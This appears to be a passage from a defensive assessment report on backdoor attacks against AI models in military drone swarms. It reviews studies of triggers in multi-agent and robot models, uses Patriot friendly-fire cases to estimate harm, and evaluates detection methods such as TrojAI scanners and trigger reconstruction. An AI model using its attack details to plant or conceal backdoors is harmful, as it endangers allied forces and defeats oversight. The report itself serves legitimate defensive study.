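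*BLAST* compares its results with those of an untampered team. It compares its attack with earlier ones only by listing their features, without running them side by side, so it can't show how much more harm the new method does. The two studies also come from the same group, so the second extends the first but doesn't independently confirm it.

### Groups that go on learning from one another

Platforms could also pass on a backdoor while they learn. In decentralised reinforcement learning, each agent trains in its own surroundings, shares its policy with the others, and adopts a combination of everyone's. In *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, Gao, Zou and colleagues (2024) split a backdoor among several malicious agents. Each shares a policy that contains only a fragment, which looks less suspicious than the whole. The honest agents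 then assemble the complete backdoor by averaging the policies they receive.

The attackers in this study control several members and their training, and they have agreed in advance how to divide the backdoor. The tests used two Atari games. In Breakout the player's paddle missed the ball at crucial moments, and in Seaquest a submarine dived out of control. Scores in both games fell sharply when the trigger was present. Gao and colleagues judge the damage similar to that of their baseline, TrojDRL, an earlier attack that puts the whole backdoor in one policy. They present the results as curves and don't give an attack success rate or the number of agents. The agents shared what they had learned but didn't play as a team, so the experiment concerns how a backdoor spreads through training, not how coordination breaks down.

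The guarantee in the title is weaker than it sounds. The proof shows that the assembled policy differs from the intended backdoor by at most 2LB, where L limits how sharply the policy's action probabilities can change with its input, and B limits the average size of the inputs that contain the trigger. But two sets of action probabilities cannot differ by more than 2 on the scale used, so the bound is informative only if LB is below 1. The proof also averages policies that all contain a fragment. If three of forty drones were malicious, their policies would make up only 7.5% of a simple average, and the other policies might outweigh them.

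This route exists only if deployed platforms exchange and merge what they learn. A buyer can close it by requiring every drone to keep its approved policy until a tested replacement is ready. This slows adaptation, which could matter in a war where the opponent changes tactics every few weeks.

### From failed tasks to chosen ones

The StarCraft and Atari results all concern backdoors that make agents fail. Research on vision-language-action models gives a better idea of what a backdoor might do to a physical machine, and whether an attacker could choose the result. These are the kind of robot model whose backdoors survived the buyer's fine-tuning in *Inject Once Survive Later*.

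Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, tested five models on a low-cost robot arm, with 100 trials for each of five tasks, such as opening a drawer or placing a block in a bin. The attacker knew nothing about the model but could poison 10% of the training data and later set the arm to a starting position that acted as the trigger, as a maintenance technician might. With the trigger present, the arm failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of trials, depending on the task and model.

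These percentages include failures that would have happened anyway. On the block task, one tampered model failed 21.4% of the time without the trigger, so its 98.3% overstates what the backdoor added. Still, the result came from a real machine, and the attacker needed less knowledge than in the StarCraft studies.

The two earlier attacks that Guo and colleagues used as baselines depend on visible objects. One of them, TrojanRobot, succeeded 80.4% to 88.4% of the time in three of four simulated task sets, but only 35.8% to 71.2% of the time on the physical arm. The new attack did not show the same drop. The simulated and physical tasks differed, so these results don't cleanly measure the gap between simulation and hardware, but they suggest that no single correction will convert a simulated success rate into a physical one.

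Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, set a harder goal. Their attack counts as successful only if the robot completes a different task the attacker chose, such as picking up a cup instead of the bowl named in the instruction. With 1% of the training demonstrations poisoned, the attack succeeded in 78.2% of cases on average across four models and four sets of simulated tasks, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier method under the same conditions. On ordinary tasks, the tampered models' average success rates were 3.1 to 4.3 percentage points below published results for untampered ones.

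The attacker in Huang and colleagues' study had full access to the model and its training. Success was lower on the longest tasks, between 64.0% and 71.4%, presumably because the robot had more steps where it could go wrong. They also report hijacking a physical robot. Their work makes it harder to argue that hidden triggers can only break a machine's behaviour. Handling a cup is far from attacking an allied vehicle, but both require a sequence of correct actions towards the wrong object. The jump from 15.5% to 78.2% also means an assessor shouldn't treat the weakness of older attacks as lasting protection.

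### How far this carries over to weapons

The StarCraft agents receive exact positions as numbers, whereas a drone has to estimate them from cameras and radio signals. Those estimates have gaps and errors, and a trigger made of movements would have to work despite them. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) also notes that a real-world attacker can alter only part of what a robot senses. These limits make the attack harder but don't rule it out, since the same paper demonstrates a reinforcement-learning backdoor on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot.

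A larger team could either weaken or strengthen a compromised drone's influence. Its movements probably matter less among forty drones than among eight, particularly if most of the others can't see it, but its messages might matter more because they could mislead more recipients. The StarCraft studies can't settle this, since their largest team had eight members and their agents did not mislead one another by message.

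The assumed access is realistic for a training contractor but much less so for an outsider. Fang and colleagues leave attacks made without inside knowledge of the system to future work. Updating the other thirty-nine policies might also weaken a backdoor that an attacker trained against the old ones. The two StarCraft studies don't test this, so an assessor shouldn't count it as protection.

The largest gap in the evidence is that neither the SMAC experiments nor the robot studies show one tampered platform causing untampered ones to attack their own side. In SMAC, an agent's attack command can name only enemy soldiers, so no backdoor trained there could have produced friendly fire. The tampered marine made its team lose by drawing others out of position, not by making them shoot at each other. The robot studies show redirection towards a chosen object, but only in a single machine with no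 teammates.

In the example group, one tampered drone could plausibly fly at the allied unit itself, and simulations suggest it could plausibly spoil the group's mission. There is no direct evidence that its movements alone could turn the other thirty-nine drones against the ally. It might turn them by sending false target reports if the software accepts these too readily, but that would be a weakness of the particular design. If all forty drones share a tampered model, none has to influence the others, so the assessor should give that case priority.

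### An experiment that would close the gap

An independent team could test the inference with the group's actual coordination policy and communications software. The team would start in a simulator that allows attacks on allies, then repeat the important cases with unarmed drones, a mock weapon release and decoys standing in for the allied unit. Testing groups of eight, twenty and forty would show whether one member's influence shrinks as the group grows.

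The team should compare a full group of working, untampered drones with groups in which one drone is missing, one drone is idle, one drone has a backdoor that directs it at the allied decoy, or every drone has that backdoor. Each group should fly with and without the trigger. Flying the untampered group with the trigger would show whether the trigger also disturbs drones that have no backdoor. The main result would be the number of untampered drones that select the allied decoy, because a mission could fail either because the group lost a drone or because one drone misled the others.

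Running the trials with target reports on and off would distinguish the effect of false messages from that of learned reliance. The team should also vary the attacker's access, from an exact copy of the teammates' policies to an outdated one. If the untampered drones select the decoy no more often than when a drone is missing, the assessor can provisionally treat a single compromised platform as the loss of one drone plus whatever that drone does itself. If they select it more often only when target reports are on, the rule for accepting reports should be changed first. If they also do so with reports off, the coordination policy is passing on the fault, and the group isn't fit to field near allied units in that form.

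## Estimating the harm to friendly forces

The backdoor experiments do not extend to friendly fire, so an estimate of the harm has to begin with automated weapons that hit friendly forces for other reasons. The best-documented cases come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The investigators' public findings on these accidents describe faulty equipment, loose classification rules and weak procedures, with no sign of tampering. Engineers wrote the rules that led to the Tornado's misclassification, so a poisoned model could not have caused it.

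### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery, which has its own radar, control station and launchers, was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Tornado was returning from Iraq and descending towards an air base in Kuwait. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The battery also sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

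The aircraft's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. Ground crew had checked the equipment before take-off and found it working, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it, which the board thought might be due to poor communications. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

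One missing set of equipment may therefore have weakened two safeguards at once. If so, an assessor who multiplied the safeguards' failure rates as if they were independent would have underestimated the risk.

The board also found the classification rules too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and hadn't focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, adds that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the problem or included it in operator training.

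### The F/A-18

Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier on 2 April when Patriot missiles shot him down near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a summary of the investigation released by US Central Command, which ran the war. According to the summary, one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also identified the aircraft as a missile. Each report made the operators more confident in the other reports, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

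Hawley (2017), an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars*. After the Tornado was shot down, he writes, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker and found White's aircraft instead.

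The accounts differ on whether anyone intended to fire, and on whether the operators misread a real aircraft or saw a missile that wasn't there. *Machine Failing* supports Hawley on the second point, explaining that Patriot radars placed close together and following the same aircraft could create "ghost tracks". If that happened here, the agreement between the batteries was poor confirmation, because their radars had jointly produced the error. Forty drones with the same recognition model could mislead their operator in the same way. If ten of them report a hostile vehicle, all ten reports may come from the same mistake.

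### How the failure rate depends on what is counted

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, later counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30-day campaign and some 60 Patriot units. Patriots may therefore have had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. At a failure rate of one in a million, two million observations would produce two failures on average. The board's full report is classified, but according to its public summary, there is often too little data to establish the exact causes.

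Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights amount to about one per 20,000 flights. The rate per engagement is far higher. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft, or 18%. The other nine match the Defense Science Board's report that Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, destroying eight and probably the ninth. *Machine Failing* counts 12 engagements and puts the friendly-fire share at 25%, but one of its three incidents was an American pilot's attack on a Patriot battery.

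Both ways of counting are valid because they answer different questions. A pilot wants to know the risk per flight, while a commander deciding whether to believe an alarm needs to know what share of alarms are false. Where friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, even a very small error rate can make a large share of alarms false. The example group would have the same problem on a road full of allied vehicles, so its assessor should ask for both errors per allied vehicle seen and errors per attack begun.

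### One fault in forty drones

Suppose the example group comes within sight of the allied unit, and each drone has a 1% chance of misidentifying it as hostile. If the drones' errors are independent, the chance that exactly k of them make the mistake is

P(k) = C(40, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(40 − k)

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k drones from forty. The expected number is 40 × 0.01 = 0.4. There is a 33% chance that at least one drone makes the mistake, but the chance of ten or more is about 6 in a trillion.

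A shared backdoor changes the result. If all forty drones detect the trigger and the attack success rate is 90%, the expected number of attackers is 36. If only five detect it, the expected number is 4.5. The 90% could also mean that each drone responds nine times out of ten, which would usually give between 32 and 40 attackers, or that all forty respond on nine occasions out of ten and none respond on the tenth. Tests on one drone can't distinguish these possibilities, so tests have to include the whole group.

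But the comparison exaggerates the difference between a backdoor and ordinary errors, because ordinary errors in a shared model aren't independent either. Forty copies viewing the same vehicle through the same fog may well all misidentify it. Reliability engineers often handle this by assigning part of a component's failure rate to causes that disable every copy together. The table applies that method to the example group, with an average error rate of 1% in each of the first three rows.

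| Assumption | Expected number of drones in error | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 0.4 | About 6 in a trillion |
| One-tenth of the error rate comes from causes affecting all forty | 0.4 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| All errors come from causes affecting all forty | 0.4 | 1 in 100 |
| All forty detect a trigger that works 90% of the time | 36 | At least 90% |

An accuracy test that reports only the 1% error rate doesn't distinguish between the first three rows, although the chance of a mass error differs by a factor of more than a billion between the first and third. The independent case is optimistic, so an assessor shouldn't use it without evidence that the drones fail separately.

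The last row applies only if a backdoor exists and someone triggers it. Let q be the probability of both in any one encounter with allies. The backdoor then adds an average of 36q misidentifications, which exceeds the 0.4 from ordinary errors only if q is above about 1.1%. For ten or more misidentifications at once, the comparison depends on how strongly the drones' ordinary errors are correlated. If those errors were independent and q were one in a million, a backdoor would be over 150,000 times more likely than ordinary errors to cause such an event. If a tenth of the error rate were shared across the drones, ordinary errors would be about a thousand times more likely than the backdoor to cause it, at the same q. Nobody has published data from which to estimate q for a weapon, but a force can measure how strongly its own drones' errors are correlated.

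Using two models, with twenty drones on each, would limit the damage from any one backdoor. An opinion article published by the U.S. Naval Institute argues for going further and never sharing a dataset between projects, while accepting that separate datasets are expensive. (Its examples of real attacks include a turtle that Google's software took for a rifle. That was an evasion attack, so it isn't evidence of poisoning in use.)

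Dividing the drones between two models makes the largest attack much less likely, but it does not reduce the average number of drones that attack. Suppose each model independently has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, and the attacker always triggers it. A group with one model then has a 1% chance of an attack by about 36 drones. With two models, the chance of an attack by about 18 drones is nearly 2%, and the chance of an attack by 36 falls to 1 in 10,000. Using two models is therefore sensible if the allied unit could survive an attack by 18 drones. The force would gain little if both models were trained on the same poisoned images.

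These figures are not casualty estimates, because a misidentified vehicle is harmed only if the drone selects it for attack, nobody stops the drone and the weapon hits. A full estimate would multiply the number of drones in error by the chance of each step, but those chances also depend on how many drones are in error. The allied unit might shoot down two drones but not thirty-six, and an operator could check one engagement far more reliably than dozens in the 100 seconds available.

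### Grounding, blame and retaliation

The shootdowns also led to restrictions that in effect took Patriot out of the war. After White's death, Hawley writes, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get authorisation. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote, 14 years later.

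A suspected backdoor could ground more drones than the group that misbehaved, because every drone with the same model would be under suspicion. Commanders could restrict Patriot by changing the rules, but drones with a suspect model might have to wait until someone had trained and tested a replacement. An attacker might value grounding the fleet more than causing casualties. Even a false but credible claim to have planted a backdoor might keep a fleet on the ground for a while.

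Soldiers also change their behaviour when they stop trusting their own side's weapons. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last e-mail home, named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns. *Machine Failing* says that pilots feared airspace covered by Patriots because the radars often locked on to them. Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the battery. According to the Defense Science Board, he believed it was an enemy missile system. Nobody was hurt, but the incident shows how mistaken attribution can lead to retaliation. An allied unit that saw drones turning towards it would have equally good reason to shoot.

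Relations between allied governments may be more resilient. British and American investigators shared information openly about the Tornado, although their public accounts emphasized different causes. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF on the British aircraft and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British board listed the failed IFF as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot system and how its crew operated it.

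In 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es by mistake. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* reports that all six crew survived and that American officials publicly thanked Kuwait for helping to recover them. Operations continued, and about a month later one of the pilots was shot down again over Iran, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026). An alliance can evidently survive a serious accident. Sabotage might be harder to survive, because the victims' government could suspect the ally that supplied the weapons of carelessness or even complicity.

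That suspicion could last a long time. The UK Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* puts the length of the Tornado investigation at 12 months. Central Command released its findings on the F/A-18 more than 20 months after the incident, and the summary didn't explain how the operators had mistaken an aircraft for a missile. With a learned model, investigators would also have to distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary error. Proof of a backdoor wouldn't by itself show who planted it or whether that person was connected to the current opponent.

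A government under pressure to respond within hours would decide without most of this information. It might blame the enemy for an accident, or blame an ally for something the enemy did. If the drones struck a neutral country, that country might treat the strike as deliberate. No public case shows a backdoor causing this kind of escalation, so the argument is based on how long investigators took to establish the facts about Patriot.

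### What the attacker has to get right

To cause this harm on purpose, an attacker must complete several steps that may be years apart. The tampered material must get into the model, and the backdoor must survive later training and updates. The model must then reach a unit that operates near allied forces at a time that matters to the attacker. The trigger must reach the drones' sensors then, and the drones must respond by attacking the people the attacker intended. If each of these five steps had a 50% chance of success, an invented figure, the whole plan would succeed about 3% of the time. An insider at the training contractor would have better odds, since the same access helps with several steps.

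Delivering the trigger may be the hardest part of the attack. If it is a physical object, someone has to place it where the drones will detect it while the allied unit is within their range. The unit may move before the trigger appears. A radio message could reach all the drones at once, but only if the attacker can get it into a channel they accept. The attacker also can't rehearse on the real system without risking exposure, and may not know if a routine update has removed the backdoor.

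The victim could discover a backdoor at any stage. An employee might report being approached by the attacker, or a tester might find the trigger by chance. Successful use could also expose the backdoor, because investigators would then have a reason to examine the model and its training records. The victim could withdraw every copy, which would prevent the attacker from using the backdoor again. An attacker may therefore prefer to save it for one important occasion, such as the first day of a war.

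### Cheaper ways to cause the same harm

Jamming is a much simpler way to cause everyday disruption. The attacker transmits noise that drowns out the radio link or satellite navigation, needs no contact inside the supplier, and can repeat this the next day. Jamming may scatter the drones or make them lose their targets, but it rarely lets the attacker choose a new target for them, so it's a poor substitute if the aim is to make them attack an ally.

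Spoofing, or transmitting false signals, comes closer. False satellite signals could bring the example group over the allied unit, 3 km from the position the drones' navigation calculates. If the drones attack whatever they find inside an assigned area, they might then attack the unit. If the recognition model has to confirm each target, it would also have to misclassify allied vehicles as hostile for the attack to happen. Encrypted signals and navigation by camera make spoofing harder.

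An attacker using an evasion attack like the patterned umbrellas to direct drones at allies would probably have to get a pattern onto or near the allied vehicles, much as they would with a physical trigger. Forged target reports might work better if the group accepts them without checking. CNA (2017), a US defence research organisation, says poor interoperability between American systems already raises the risk of friendly fire and could be a bigger problem with autonomous ones. An attacker could exploit weak links between systems without needing a backdoor.

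Forces can harm their own side without any action by an opponent. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024, and *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a command investigation blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. In the example group, ordinary errors at the assumed 1% rate would produce about 40 misidentifications across a hundred encounters with allies. A 3% chance of one triggered attack would add about one more on average.

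A backdoor's main advantage over the cheaper methods is that it can still work after the defender has countered them. For example, if a drone can finish its attack under jamming, nobody can call it back. The most likely user of a backdoor is therefore a state that already has access to a supplier and wants a single, large surprise. Against other opponents, an assessor would usually save more allied lives by reducing ordinary misidentification and securing the links. If a hostile state could reach a supplier's staff or pretrained model, the estimate should include the case in which all forty drones turn on friendly forces at once.

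## Searching a model for hidden triggers

Assessors who can't trace every stage of a model's history can still search the model for a backdoor. The method depends on what the supplier hands over. If assessors have the training data, they can look for poisoned examples. If they have only the finished model, they can try to reconstruct a trigger or look for traces of tampering in the weights. If the supplier delivers a sealed system, they can only run it and try to set off a backdoor. None of these methods can guarantee that a model has no backdoor, but each can catch some that an accuracy test would miss.

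### Screening the training data

Screening assumes that a trigger pushes the model towards the same answer in much the same way in every poisoned example, whatever else the example contains. Analysts therefore run the data through the model, record what drove each answer, and inspect any small group of examples that differs from the rest.

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, developed a version of this method, partly at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. It applies to networks whose internal units either pass a signal on or output zero. For any one input, the units that output zero drop out, and the remaining connections form the "active paths" from the input to the answer. Along those paths the calculation reduces to a weighted sum, so each input feature has a measurable contribution:

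φ_ij = β_ij × x_ij

Here x_ij is the value of feature j in example i, and β_ij is the combined weight of the active paths leading from that feature. The method groups examples with similar contributions and compares each group with the largest one, which should represent normal behaviour. A feature that matters much more in a small group than in the largest may be part of a trigger.

The military argument for this work is that the shortage of labelled data described earlier may lead a force to use open datasets. Høyheim and colleagues also cite NATO's AI strategy, which requires AI models to be reliable. However, they tested the method only on a model with about 10,500 weights that sorts network traffic records into benign and malicious. The traffic came from simulated attacks on a small company network. They put a trigger in 1% of the records and relabelled the malicious ones among them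 as benign.

In the first test, the trigger was an unusual value in one field of the record. The model recognised 91.3% of malicious records without it and 5.2% with it. Of the 3,236 records with the trigger value in the two main groups, all but three were in the smaller group. In the second test, the trigger used two fields, and 430 of the 3,573 records with the trigger (12%) ended up among the ordinary traffic. The trigger was still easy to identify, but the weaker separation suggests that more complicated triggers could be harder to find.

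The researchers then removed the connections that the trigger relied on. With the trigger present, the model detected about 91% of malicious records in the first test and 90% in the second, where it had previously detected none. Performance on clean data barely changed, and the model needed no retraining.

These results are good, but they come from an easy case. Høyheim and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, used a single dataset and ran no competing method on it. Their method also can't distinguish a backdoor from an innocent but overly strong correlation, so someone who knows the subject has to judge each suspicious group. The method would probably be difficult to apply to drone images. A field in a traffic record always means the same thing, but a painted sign can appear anywhere in an image, so its effect would not show up in the same pixels each time.

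The method also needs data in which the trigger appears, and a buyer rarely has the data behind a pretrained model.

### Sets of models with known backdoors

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, launched TrojAI in 2019. The programme, which was behind the software tools described earlier, began with the case of a buyer who receives only a finished model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme's test teams built 19,264 models and tampered with roughly half of them. The models ranged from tiny game-playing agents to language models with 9 billion parameters.

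The programme ran as a series of rounds, each with its own task. Research teams received labelled models to practise on, then submitted detection programs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute ran the programs without an internet connection on hidden models, so nobody could examine the test models by hand. Most rounds had a second hidden set to check whether a team had tuned its program too closely to the first.

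Ordinary mistakes by clean models caused many false alarms. A clean model that regularly confuses two kinds of sign can look as if someone trained it to confuse them. The test teams therefore made the models as accurate as they could and left out more than 28,000 that were either spare or not accurate enough. A contractor's less accurate recognition model could set off more false alarms than the TrojAI results suggest.

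### Reconstructing a trigger

Trigger reconstruction, which researchers also call trigger inversion, works backwards from the answer an attacker might want. Analysts take ordinary images and use an optimisation program to find a small change that makes the model give that answer. In a simple version, the program looks for the change d that minimises

average error of g(x + d) relative to t + λ × size of d

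where g is the suspect model, x an ordinary image, t the attacker's presumed answer, and λ a setting that controls how strongly the program prefers small changes. Suppose a small patch makes the model label nearly every allied vehicle "hostile", while every other label needs a much larger patch. The small patch may then be close to a planted trigger.

This method assumes that the trigger is small and looks much the same each time. According to Reese and colleagues, it can work poorly if several triggers lead to the same answer or if the trigger resembles ordinary data. It can also find weaknesses that nobody planted. In clean object detectors, which locate and label objects in an image, some patches change the answer more than half the time. An imperfect reconstruction of a planted trigger may work only 50% to 70% of the time, so the success rate alone doesn't distinguish a planted trigger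 from a natural weakness.

The search is slow because analysts don't know which object the attacker wants to change, what it should change into, or where the patch should go. When researchers adapted existing scanners to object detectors, checking one model took 50 hours on average, while TrojAI's limit was ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising combinations of object, target and patch location early.

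An assessor can shorten the search further by starting with the most dangerous errors. A model with 20 labels has 380 possible changes from one label to another, but only a few turn an allied vehicle into a hostile one. Checking only those changes would miss a trigger that makes the model detect a hostile vehicle on empty ground beside the allied unit, so the assessor should go on to search for other errors.

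### Examining the weights

Tampering changes a model's weights and may leave a statistical trace in them. Analysts can summarise the weights in each layer by their average, spread and extreme values, then train a second program to tell clean models from tampered ones. The method is usually quick. One TrojAI team scored all the models in a reinforcement-learning round in about ten minutes, but a round of object detectors took the same team 34 hours.

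Preparing the examples takes the most work, because the second program needs clean and tampered models that resemble the one being examined. TrojAI typically supplied more than a hundred per round, though in one experiment with small image models, 20 were enough for good results. A weapons buyer would have to train a set of models for this purpose and guess how an attacker would have tampered with the one being examined.

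The search is easier if the contractor fine-tuned a published model, because analysts can subtract the original weights and examine only what changed. But if the published model already contained the backdoor, subtracting the weights cancels it out, because it is in both versions. Larger models are harder to check because an attacker can spread the tampering over many small changes. Even when the analysis correctly flags a model, it produces only a score, so the assessor has no trigger to test.

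### How well the detectors worked

TrojAI's main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen tampered model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the highest scores Reese and colleagues list for each method in selected rounds. A dash means they list no score for that method.

| Task and date of round | Trigger reconstruction | Weight analysis |
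|---|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.93 | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Grid navigation, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid navigation with random obstacles, August 2023 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Answering questions about a text, August 2023 | – | 0.97 |
| Recognising malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
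| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – |

The two object-detection rounds are the most relevant to a drone's recognition model. The first used one dataset and two model designs, and both methods did well. The second used several datasets and three designs. Trigger reconstruction still worked, but weight analysis fell to 0.75, and another team's version, which had scored 0.96 in the first round, did little better than guessing. An assessor whose drone uses an unusual model design should expect results closer to those of the second round.

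The perfect score for language models is limited evidence because the hidden set contained only 12 models. The triggers in that round were also fixed phrases paired with fixed replies. The tampered models had seen these phrases so often in training that they tended to complete them when given the first word, which made the triggers easy to find. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, with too many possible inputs for the traditional methods. The result is weak support for trusting a language interface that commands drones.

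The test teams also ran detectors from each of three early image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds. Most did much worse outside their own round, even though the task was similar. One group's later detectors did better, with good results on the first of the three rounds and fair results on the second. Adapting a detector from images to language took substantial new work.

Sorting a model's weights by size before analyzing them can make detection more or less accurate, depending on the models. It raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of small image models trained from random starting points, but lowered it from 1.0 to 0.80 for a set of larger TrojAI models. An assessor can't tell whether to trust the sorted or unsorted version without trying both on similar models known to have or lack hidden triggers.

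### Policies that control movement

The grid-navigation rounds tested agents trained by reinforcement learning, which could also be used to train a drone group's coordination policy. Each agent had to cross a small grid to a green square without touching lava. The tampered agents did this until they met the trigger, then headed for the lava. In the first round, the trigger altered the agent's input in a way the game never would. In the second, the trigger was a rare pattern that could occur naturally, as a trigger on a battlefield might. Trigger reconstruction scored 1.00 in both rounds.

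These agents were very simple, however. They saw only the 49 squares in front of them, and the models in the first round averaged about a third of a megabyte. The programme later built a set with a simulated car-like robot, in which the trigger was the way bystanders moved around it. This is closer to the StarCraft backdoors, whose trigger was a sequence of enemy movements. A sequence is harder to search for than a single pattern. If a bystander can move in eight directions or stay still, five moves already allow 59,049 sequences.

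TrojAI did only brief work on teams of agents, with mixed results, and none of its four reinforcement-learning sets contains one. Reese and colleagues suspect that backdoors in groups could be much harder to find, because the members might split the malicious behaviour between them or help conceal it. The grid scores therefore give little assurance about a policy for forty drones.

PADEX is a method for finding poisoning in a simulated drone group. In *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms*, Asadi, Rădulescu and Nowé (2025) simulated drones that form small teams to observe a point of interest. They trained a model on 10,000 solved cases to predict the best teams from the drones' positions. They then poisoned the training data with false positions and poor team choices, and measured how much each drone's position influenced the predictions of the clean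 and poisoned models.

Asadi and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes identifiable above 10% of the data, but their statistical test doesn't support a threshold that low. With 20% poisoned, the difference from the clean model could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.26). The difference was clear only at 30% and 40%, with p-values below 0.001. At 40%, the model's accuracy had fallen from 91% to 63%, which an ordinary accuracy test would have caught.

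PADEX was also not tested on a hidden trigger, because the poisoning made the model worse overall. The backdoors in the network-traffic study needed only 1% of the data. Comparing a suspect policy with a trusted one is still sensible, but a buyer who had a trusted policy could field that one instead.

The assessor could commission a small version of TrojAI to find out whether any detector works on the example group's coordination policy. One team would train several dozen policies in the group's simulator and plant backdoors in some of them. A second team, without knowing which ones, would try to pick them out. This would take a lot of computing time, but it would give an error rate for the kind of model the force intends to use.

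### How many alarms would be false

TrojAI's sets were about half tampered, whereas a force would hope that very few of its models are. This greatly changes the meaning of an alarm. If p is the share of models that are tampered, s the share of tampered models the detector catches, and f the share of clean models it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are true = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

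The Purdue and Massachusetts scanner classified 94% of 594 object detectors correctly. Suppose it is 94% accurate on both tampered and clean models, and a force uses it to check 1,000 models.

| Tampered models in 1,000 | Tampered models caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 470 | 30 | 6% |
| 10 | 9.4 | 59.4 | 86% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 59.9 | 98% |

With ten tampered models, the scanner would raise about 69 alarms, of which only nine or so would be real. If the force rejected every flagged model, it would discard about 59 good ones. The scanner would be useless if staff got used to false alarms and started ignoring its alarms altogether.

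At least half the alarms in this case would be real only if the scanner wrongly flagged no more than about 0.95% of clean models. Showing that it meets this standard would take more than the 304 clean models in its evaluation. Even if the scanner had flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.98%.

A second detector could reduce false alarms. If it were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first one's, about 71% of the models flagged by both would have been tampered with. The pair would miss slightly more than one of the ten tampered models. But the errors may well be related, because both detectors could flag a clean model that has a natural weakness.

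If ten of 1,000 models have been tampered with, passing the scan lowers the chance that a given model is one of them from 1% to about 0.06%. That holds only if the attacker has not prepared for the scanner. If the attacker had practised against a published scanner until it caught only two in ten tampered models, the chance after a pass would be about 0.85%, so passing would give the force almost no reassurance.

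An alarm should therefore start an investigation. If the scanner has reconstructed a trigger, analysts can add it to hundreds of new images and compare the suspect model's answers with those of an independently trained model, as investigators would after an incident. Even if the cause is an ordinary weakness, it needs fixing because an opponent could exploit it.

Repairing a tampered model is less reliable than replacing it. TrojAI scored repairs by multiplying the share of the attack success rate they removed by the share of normal performance they kept. The best repair on one leaderboard for language models scored 0.52 out of 1. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. For a small recognition model, training a replacement from a different starting model and checked data may be simpler.

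### Red-team trials on the whole system

A red team plays the attacker. It can show the drones unusual objects, send them odd but valid messages, or fly other aircraft around them in patterns. It doesn't need access to the data or the weights, so it is the only one of these methods that can be used on a sealed system. It can also test things a scan of the model can't, such as whether the other drones accept a false target report and whether the operator notices in time.

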